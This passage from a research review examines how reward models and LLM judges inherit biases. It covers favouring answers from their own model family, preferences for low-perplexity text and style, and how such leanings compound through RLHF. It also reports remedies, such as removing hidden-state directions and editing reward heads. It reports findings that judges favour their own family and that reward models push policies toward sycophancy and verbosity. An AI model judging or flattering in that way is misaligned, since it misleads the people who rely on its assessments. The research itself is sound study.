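Both reward models score Llama's answers highest on average, perhaps because those answers are the best. The preference for a reward model's own family appears when we compare the scores that the two reward models give to the same model's answers. Qwen's answers get 0.67 from the Qwen-based reward model but only 0.42 from the Llama-based one. This comparison would still be fair if Qwen's answers were better, as long as both reward models responded equally to the difference in quality, because both scores would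 rise.

In the real data, each group of reward models ranked its own family's answers higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call this lean slight but statistically significant. It persisted when they separated the reward models by training data, so it meets the definition of an inherited bias. The preference labels also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tülu preference set, which includes answers written by Tülu, ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork set did.

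Reward models' preference for text from their own family seems to come at least partly from instruction tuning. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't explain why Tülu-based reward models ranked Tülu's answers higher than Llama-based ones did.

Differences in quality cancel only if all the reward models recognize quality equally well. A Qwen-based reward model might rank Qwen's answers higher because it is better at recognizing their strengths, or because it misses the kinds of mistakes that Qwen models make. Either could produce the same ranks as a preference for Qwen's style.

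### Family preference in language models used as judges

More evidence comes from language models prompted to judge which of two answers is better. These judges have no new scoring head and little or no preference training for the task, so their biases show the backbone's influence more directly than a reward model's scores do.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families compare answers from the same four families. They used 194 prompts, all six pairings of families and both orders of presentation, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, only those of a relative. The support that judge family j gives to answers from family c is the share of comparisons those answers win, with a half for each pair on which the judge changed its verdict when the order changed. Awuni and colleagues break it down as

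P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc

where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and g_jc is the extra support they get from judge j. Each set of terms adds up to zero over the four families.

One might measure family preference by comparing a judge's support for its own family, f, with its average support for the other three. But the b terms of the other three families average −b_f/3, and the same goes for the g terms, so the difference is

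(4/3)(b_f + g_ff)

This mixes family preference with the strength of the family's answers. Comparing different judges' support for the same answers removes b_f and leaves (4/3)g_ff. The ranking test in RewardBench 2 makes the same kind of comparison. The table shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The last column can be calculated from the support figures, because each judge's support for the four families adds up to 200%.

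| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Difference between judges, in points | Difference within its own judge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The two judges favor their own families equally, but the last column makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen's answers are stronger. The preference remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. It may be larger than the table suggests, because the judges reversed their verdicts on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and counting these pairs as ties hides any preference on them.

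Other studies mostly find a family preference, but not in every family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges after controlling for quality, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. These judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each answering model's overall record.

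*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than human raters do, then subtracts the same difference for six control judges. For example, if a judge prefers those answers 10 points more often than people do, and the control judges prefer them 6 points more often, the family preference would be 4 points. The other 6 points reflect a preference that language models share. The family preference was positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

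*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models chose between a description written by a person and one written by one of the same five models. Its main finding is that the models share a taste for model-written text. For products, each model chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models favored their own text by 1.9 percentage points more than this shared taste predicts, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.4 points.

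This null result doesn't contradict the findings from Awuni and colleagues' panel. Each choice in the null result was between model-written and human-written text, so a shared preference for model-written text may have determined many of the choices, leaving few that a smaller preference among models could affect. A reward model in training usually compares two answers written by language models, which is closer to the panel's setting.

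Reward models may also share a preference for certain language models' answers. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models give some language models' answers disproportionately high scores compared with those models' ratings from human votes on Chatbot Arena. If reward models with different backbones all overrate the same language model's answers, the comparison in RewardBench 2 cancels this out, as it does real differences in quality.

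### Is self-preference a preference for low perplexity?

A prominent explanation is that judges favor text with low perplexity, which their own text tends to have. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) first proposed this in 2024 in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had eight language models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena on which people had already voted. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest self-preference among the eight models.

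This measure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so some of the other 278 votes may reflect one person's unusual taste or a careless click. Even an unbiased judge would disagree with such votes.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared verdicts with perplexity for the six judges whose probabilities they could obtain. Four favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, these four were about as likely to favor their own answers as another model's. All six judges gave their own answers lower perplexity on average, so a preference for low perplexity would look like self-preference.

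The evidence is incomplete because GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, was not among the six. One of the four judges, a Pythia model from OpenAssistant, had a slightly negative self-preference, even though it favored low-perplexity text and assigned low perplexity to its own text. Perplexity therefore can't be the only influence on how a judge rates its own answers.

The panel of Awuni and colleagues partly supports the explanation. Judges assigned their own family's answers an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers, so each token was about twice as likely. Adding this likelihood to the regression cut the coefficient for family preference by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still significant. The reduction doesn't show that likelihood causes 61% of the preference, since learning a certain way of answering may lead a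 judge to find such answers both likely and good. The likelihood measure also covered only the first 400 characters.

Comparing answers in different languages tests the effect of large differences in familiarity. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between an English answer and one in another language, only one of which was correct. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, preference had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity, which therefore explained 9% to 16% of the variance. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge still favored English over Chinese. Adding language to the regression improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Perplexity was hard to measure cleanly here, so the language terms may have captured some of its effect.

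Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, argue against familiarity more directly. Ten language models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeating this 30 times, and then all ten rated the selections from 1 to 7. Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

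Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After adjustment for the selections' quality and the judges' severity, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. They also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them.

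This experiment shows how easily quality and severity can be mistaken for self-preference, but it is a weak test of the perplexity explanation. All the models chose from the same prewritten sentences, which removed the differences in wording that make a model's own text predictable to it. The study also did not measure perplexity. Chae and colleagues found that telling a judge that a selection was its own, instead of another model's, raised the score by 0.43 points regardless of which model had made it. Reward models normally don't see this label, so the effect can't explain the lean towards same-family text in RewardBench 2.

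Part of the preference seems to come from style. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate three other language models give those answers. When another model rewrote all the answers in one "attractive" style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Post-training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both.

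Chen and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists before instruction tuning, because pretrained judges showed it too. In one comparison, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B had a self-preference of 25.6 points and the instruction-tuned version 0.2. But poor judgment can also produce a high score. If a model's answers should win 10% of the time and it picks winners at random, they will win about 50% of the time, which would count as 40 points of self-preference. Small and pretrained models are most likely to judge this badly.

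Even a complete explanation of this bias in judges might not apply to reward models, which usually lack the word-predicting layer that produces a judge's verdict. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models' scores didn't especially follow likelihood under their own backbones. The preference for same-family text in RewardBench 2 may therefore depend on stylistic features in the hidden states rather than perplexity.

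### Style learned from preference data

Reward models may instead learn a family's style from the answers in their preference data, as Fein and colleagues suspected.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found signs of this in PRISM, a set of about 58,000 preference pairs. On the first turn of each PRISM conversation, users rated answers from a pool of 21 language models. The researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. They then calculated

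memorization = average P(user's choice | pair in training) − average P(user's choice | pair held out)

where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the user chose. If the probability is 0.9 with the pair in training and 0.4 without it, memorization is 0.5. A value near zero means that the reward model does equally well, or equally badly, without having seen the pair.

The researchers used features of the answers, such as length, politeness and the language model that wrote them, to predict how much the reward models had memorized each pair. In PRISM, the two strongest predictors were which language model wrote the answers and how strongly the user preferred the chosen one. The reward models had learned to favor answers from certain language models, broadly the ones users favored. When a user chose an answer from a less popular language model, reward models that had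 not been trained on the pair often got it wrong. Those that had been trained on it did better because they had memorized the exception.

These are associations, and training for three passes probably increased memorization. All the reward models had Llama backbones, so the study can't show whether a backbone learns its own family's style more readily. But it shows that a preference for certain writers can come from the labels.

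The labels in the final preference set can't fully explain the bias toward same-family text in RewardBench 2, because the bias remained among reward models trained on the same data. These labels could still contribute if each backbone learns its own family's style more easily. Earlier labels could also contribute, since the later Tülu backbones had already been trained on preferences that included Tülu's own answers.

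### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would be to train a Llama-based and a Qwen-based reward model on the same sets of answer pairs, with the sets differing in which model families wrote the answers. Researchers would then compare how the two reward models rank new answers from both families. "Own-family lean" in the table means that each reward model ranks its own family's answers higher than the other reward model does.

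| Answers in the training pairs | If the backbone alone causes the lean | If the labels alone cause the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Neither family | Own-family lean | No preference for either family |
| Both families, with Llama's usually preferred | Own-family lean, with both models shifted towards Llama | Both models favor Llama equally |
| Both families, with Qwen's usually preferred | Own-family lean, with both models shifted towards Qwen | Both models favor Qwen equally |

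If a reward model favoured its own family's text only when the training pairs included text from both families, the backbone would be affecting how easily the model learns a style from the labels. Repeating the experiment with the pretrained versions of both backbones would rule out the influence of earlier preference labels. Rewriting the test answers in a common style, as Chen and colleagues did, would show how much of any bias depends on style.

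Community Alignment, a preference set that Verhoeven and colleagues used for comparison with PRISM, could supply part of the data for a test. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all its answers, so every comparison is between two Llama answers and the labels can't directly favour one family over another. If a Llama and a Qwen reward model trained on this set each favoured text from their own family, that preference could not come from labels that compared the families.

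## Effects on the models trained with these rewards, and remedies

A policy starts as a language model with its own biases. If the reward model has the same biases, training can strengthen them, because the reward favors answers the policy already tends to give.

### How a small leaning could compound

The formula for the best policy, derived earlier, gives the size of this effect. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a quality term r\* and an inherited term a · log(reference). Here "reference" is the probability that the policy's starting model gives the answer, and a sets the strength of the leaning. The best policy is then proportional to

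reference · exp( (r\* + a · log(reference)) / λ ) = reference^(1 + a/λ) · exp(r\*/λ)

With a = 0.1 and a KL penalty of λ = 0.05, the exponent on the reference model's probability is 3, instead of the 1 it would be without the inherited term. If the reference model writes "freedom" twice as often as "love" and the two answers are equally good, the trained policy will write "freedom" eight times as often as "love". The share of "freedom" among these two answers rises from 67% to 89%.

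The value of a in this illustration is invented, but the reward gap behind it is only 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. With that gap, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a rater would choose "freedom" 51.7% of the time. Such a small leaning would hardly show up in an ordinary accuracy test. It matters in training because a small λ magnifies every reward gap, but that includes gaps in quality. If "love" had a quality score just 0.1 higher, the odds would be about 1.1 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. Compounding is therefore most likely to matter for questions whose answers are about equally good.

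The tests of likelihood bias described earlier found at most a weak general tendency, so *a* is probably close to zero for text as a whole. The formula still applies to a single contrast, such as agency versus communion, if the reward and the starting model favor the same side. Training also usually stops before the policy reaches its optimum, which would weaken the effect.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which the reward is the starting model's log-likelihood, with no KL penalty. The best policy then gives only the most likely answer. In practice, reinforcement learning with this reward was highly unstable.

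A reward can also rise with likelihood for reasons other than an inherited term. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse, the loss of variety in a language model's answers after preference training, to raters' systematic preference for familiar text. The formula is the same in that case, but changing the reward model's backbone wouldn't help, because the bias would be in the labels.

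### Preference collapse

The starting model affects the trained policy even if the reward model is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show this by rewriting the best policy for two answers as

policy odds = reference odds × reward odds

where the reward odds are exp(reward gap/λ). With λ = 1, these are the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the reward model reflects this exactly, and the starting model says "apples" 80% of the time. The odds are then 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3, so the policy says "apples" 90% of the time.

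If the starting model almost never gives a particular answer, the policy will almost never give it either, even if a large minority of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Differences in length may explain much of this imbalance, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for one answer's content.

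One remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, −log π(y | x), so that the best policy depends only on the reward. Applied directly, this produced unnatural text, and the OPT policy's perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard method. A modified version keeps the KL penalty for answers to which the starting model assigns very low probability. This version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for OPT.

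The remedy makes a policy follow the reward model more closely, including any bias the reward model inherited. In the illustration above, replacing the KL penalty with a variety bonus of the same strength lowers the exponent from 3 to 2, so the odds of "freedom" become 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. Christian and colleagues write that work on regularization addresses "only half the problem" because the reward itself also carries the bias.

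### When the reward model and policy have different lineages

The clearest evidence that a reward model's backbone affects the trained policy is about the policy's skills rather than its values. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train policies with PPO. Every policy started from Tülu 3 8B after its first tuning stage, when the model averaged 54.1 on nine ability tests. They also used reward models for best-of-N sampling, choosing among 16 answers from the same starting model without training it.

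In the table, the best-of-N and PPO scores are averages over different sets of tasks, so the best-of-N scores can be compared with each other but not with the PPO scores.

| Backbone of the reward model | Preference labels | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
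| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, deliberately weak | Tülu | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the most accurate and the best at picking answers, yet they barely improved the policy. One of the deliberately weak Tülu reward models, with a RewardBench 2 score of 42.0, trained a policy as good as the best one from a Llama reward model. Even when the reward models were all trained on both sets of labels, for one pass and at the same learning rate, a Tülu reward model led to a score of 60.4, while two Llama reward models led to 54.5 and 55.8.

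Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama, so the mismatch must depend on something that changed in later training. But the reward model and policy don't need to start from the same checkpoint. Two of the nine successful reward models were built on Tülu's final stage, after reinforcement learning, and their policies scored 59.8 and 59.9.

The cause is unclear. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models' sensitivity to the style of particular language models may contribute. Another possibility is that a Llama reward model scores the starting policy's answers accurately but is inaccurate on the new kinds of answers that appear as the policy changes. Best-of-N would not reveal this problem, because its candidates all come from the unchanged starting policy.

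The scale of the rewards could also matter. If the Llama reward models' scores are more spread out, the same KL penalty restrains the policy less. Malik and colleagues confirmed the gap with a lower penalty of 0.0325, but a higher one would test this explanation better. They also used only one starting policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would show whether matching lineages help in general or Tülu reward models work better with PPO.

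Their practical advice is to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own backbone instead of downloading the finished model. The results support this for skills, but it could compound leanings in values, because the reward model and the policy would then share a lineage.

### Whether a value leaning reaches the policy

Christian and colleagues state that the bias shows up in meaningful differences in downstream behavior, but they infer this from the ten highest-scoring tokens and did not train a policy with their reward models. Malik and colleagues tested skills in their PPO runs, and Murthy and colleagues used a single reward model throughout theirs. None of these studies traces a single value leaning from a backbone through a reward model into a policy.

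There is better evidence for each step separately. The controlled training runs described earlier show that changing the backbone can change a reward model's values. The evidence for the step from reward model to policy comes from other biases. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two policies, each once with a reward model built on Mistral 7B and once after editing that model's reward head to reduce biases such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. Lower scores are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

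| Policy | Reward model used in training | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

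The original reward model made both policies wordier and slightly more sycophantic, and the edited one had little of this effect. Since only the reward head changed, the difference in the policies comes from the reward model, apart from chance variation between runs.

A bias can weaken as it passes from the reward model to the policy, however. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a bias to test whether an outsider could detect that a company trains on its users' documents. They put a rare marker in some documents and gave feedback that favored answers with an odd feature, such as a string of emojis, whenever the marker was present. If the training data includes these documents, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy should become more likely to produce the feature when the marker appears.

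Altering about 1% of the data had a weak but detectable effect on the policy. On a question-answering task, the test identified 67% of the policies trained on documents, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz conclude that reinforcement learning weakens a reward model's biases instead of amplifying them.

That case differs from the compounding illustration, which it seems to contradict. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, and a policy rarely writes a planted string of emojis by itself. An inherited bias favors answers that a policy from the same lineage already gives often, so it may reach the policy more easily than a planted bias, though these experiments can't confirm that.

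A direct test would take fairly little compute, because Christian and colleagues have released the checkpoints of their matched reward models. Researchers could sample many answers to value questions from a third language model, score them with the Llama and Gemma reward models, and compare how often each model's top-scoring answers stress achievement or relationships. Training a policy with each reward model would then show whether any difference persists after reinforcement learning.

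### Choosing or combining backbones

The simplest remedy is to choose a backbone with the desired leanings. Christian and colleagues argue that a developer's choice of base model is as much about values as about performance, but their results don't identify a neutral option. Gemma and Qwen reward models favored communion more than Llama ones did, and nobody asked the raters how much weight each value should have. A reward model may also train a policy less well if the two come from different lineages.

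Using different backbones for the policy and reward model wouldn't necessarily balance their biases either. Suppose the starting policy favors "freedom" over "love" by 2 to 1, while the reward model's backbone favors "love" by 2 to 1. With the values of a and λ from before, the odds of "freedom" become 2 × (1/2)², or 1 to 2. The trained policy favors "love", as the reward model does, because the reward counts twice as much as the starting policy in this example.

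A developer could also put the scores of reward models with different backbones on a common scale and average them. In the earlier illustration with two backbones, the gaps in favor of a warm answer were 1 and −1, so the average would be 0. Real biases are unlikely to cancel exactly, and those that all the backbones share would remain, as they did in the ensembles that varied only the pretraining seed. Christian and colleagues tested neither crossing nor averaging backbones, so it is unclear how well either would reduce the biases on agency and communion.

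The researchers' own runs provide evidence for one remedy, more preference data, which narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma but not the gap with Qwen.

### Removing a direction from the hidden state

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to an unwanted feature, then remove it before the reward head computes the score. For length, they collect the hidden states of long and short correct answers to the same questions, subtract the average of the short ones from the average of the long ones, and scale the result to length 1. With p for this direction, the corrected hidden state is

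h′ = h − α (p · h) p

where α = 1 removes the direction completely and α = 0.5 removes half of it.

In the illustration with two backbones, warmth corresponds to the direction (0, 1), and the heads are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Removing the warmth direction has the same effect as changing both heads to (2, 0), so neither reward model would favor warm or cold answers. The gap between correct and incorrect answers would shrink only from 2.5 to 2.

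On real reward models, the method worked well for length. Removing the length direction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts, and from 0.076 to 0.007 on school mathematics problems. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Before the correction, adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction also reduced this penalty on hedging, and the models then preferred a hedged answer mainly when they had misjudged the question. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% before any correction to 69.3% after all of them together.

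Length and hedging biases are not known to be inherited. The closest thing to a test on an inherited bias concerns calibration, on which both Llama reward models had done better than both Qwen ones. Fein and colleagues removed the directions associated with stating low, medium or high confidence. The table shows how strongly the preferred confidence level then correlated with correctness.

| Reward model | No removal | Half removed | Fully removed |
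|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Removing half of the directions almost eliminated the gap between the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models. Removing all of them further improved the models built on Qwen but damaged those built on Llama, probably because it discarded useful information about confidence.

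The method failed for sycophancy, because Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. They argue that it can't work for model style either, because style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt. This matters here because a reward model's preference for text from its own family probably depends at least partly on style. They also warn that correcting one feature may shift a bias to a correlated feature.

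Biases involving agency and communion may be just as difficult to correct, because the difference between Gemma and Llama reward models reversed on prompts about the worst thing. If a direction represented communion in the same way for both kinds of prompt, removing it would change the scores of communion words the same way on both. That would reduce the difference between the models on one kind of prompt and could increase it on the other. A successful correction would have to target something more specific, such as how strongly the model associates relationships with what is good.

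### Editing the reward head

BiasReducer changes only the weights of the reward head, w. For an unwanted attribute with direction C, the new head is essentially

w′ = w − s · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

where s is the strength of the edit. With a linear head, this gives the same scores as removing the direction from the hidden state, so the two methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions and strengths.

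Liu and colleagues cover seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. They first train a small network to represent each attribute as a separate number, using preference pairs and answers rewritten to change one attribute at a time. For each attribute, the direction C is the covariance between its number and the hidden states. They then choose the strength that changes the scores most without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

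For a new data set, the method selects the attributes that affect the scores most. This requires only the answers and their original scores, not preference labels. The table compares its average accuracy over five reward models with that of another method, which trains the reward model further on modified data.

| Benchmark | Original | Further training | Edited head |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
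| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The edits improved accuracy most on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from human votes in which style conflicts with preference. The edited models were still right only about half the time on it, no better than guessing. The edits seem to have removed much of style's misleading influence without making the reward models good at recognizing what people preferred.

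None of the seven attributes is a value such as agency, and the study doesn't compare backbones on identical labels, so it doesn't test inherited biases. It could easily be extended to do so. One of the five reward models is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that uses Yang and colleagues' design, and it is apparently the model that ranked "freedom" first. Repeating the exhaustive token search on this model before and after editing would show whether the current edits affect agency and communion. Liu and colleagues could also add agency as an eighth attribute by rewriting answers to stress achievement more or less.

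It is harder to decide how strong such an edit should be. For length, there is a reasonable target, since padding a correct answer shouldn't make it score below a wrong one. There is no comparable rule for how much an answer about freedom should score relative to one about love. Setting the weight to zero would also erase any real preference the raters have, and limiting the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs does little to prevent this if few of those pairs involve the two values.

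To obtain a target, a developer could ask raters to compare answers that differ mainly in the value they stress. The developer could then use these labels to set the strength of an edit, or add them directly to the training data. The random prefixes that Kumar and colleagues added to training pairs worked similarly, but against a bias that came mostly from the labels. Christian and colleagues say researchers still need to develop remedies for inherited values, including reweighting, augmenting and filtering data.
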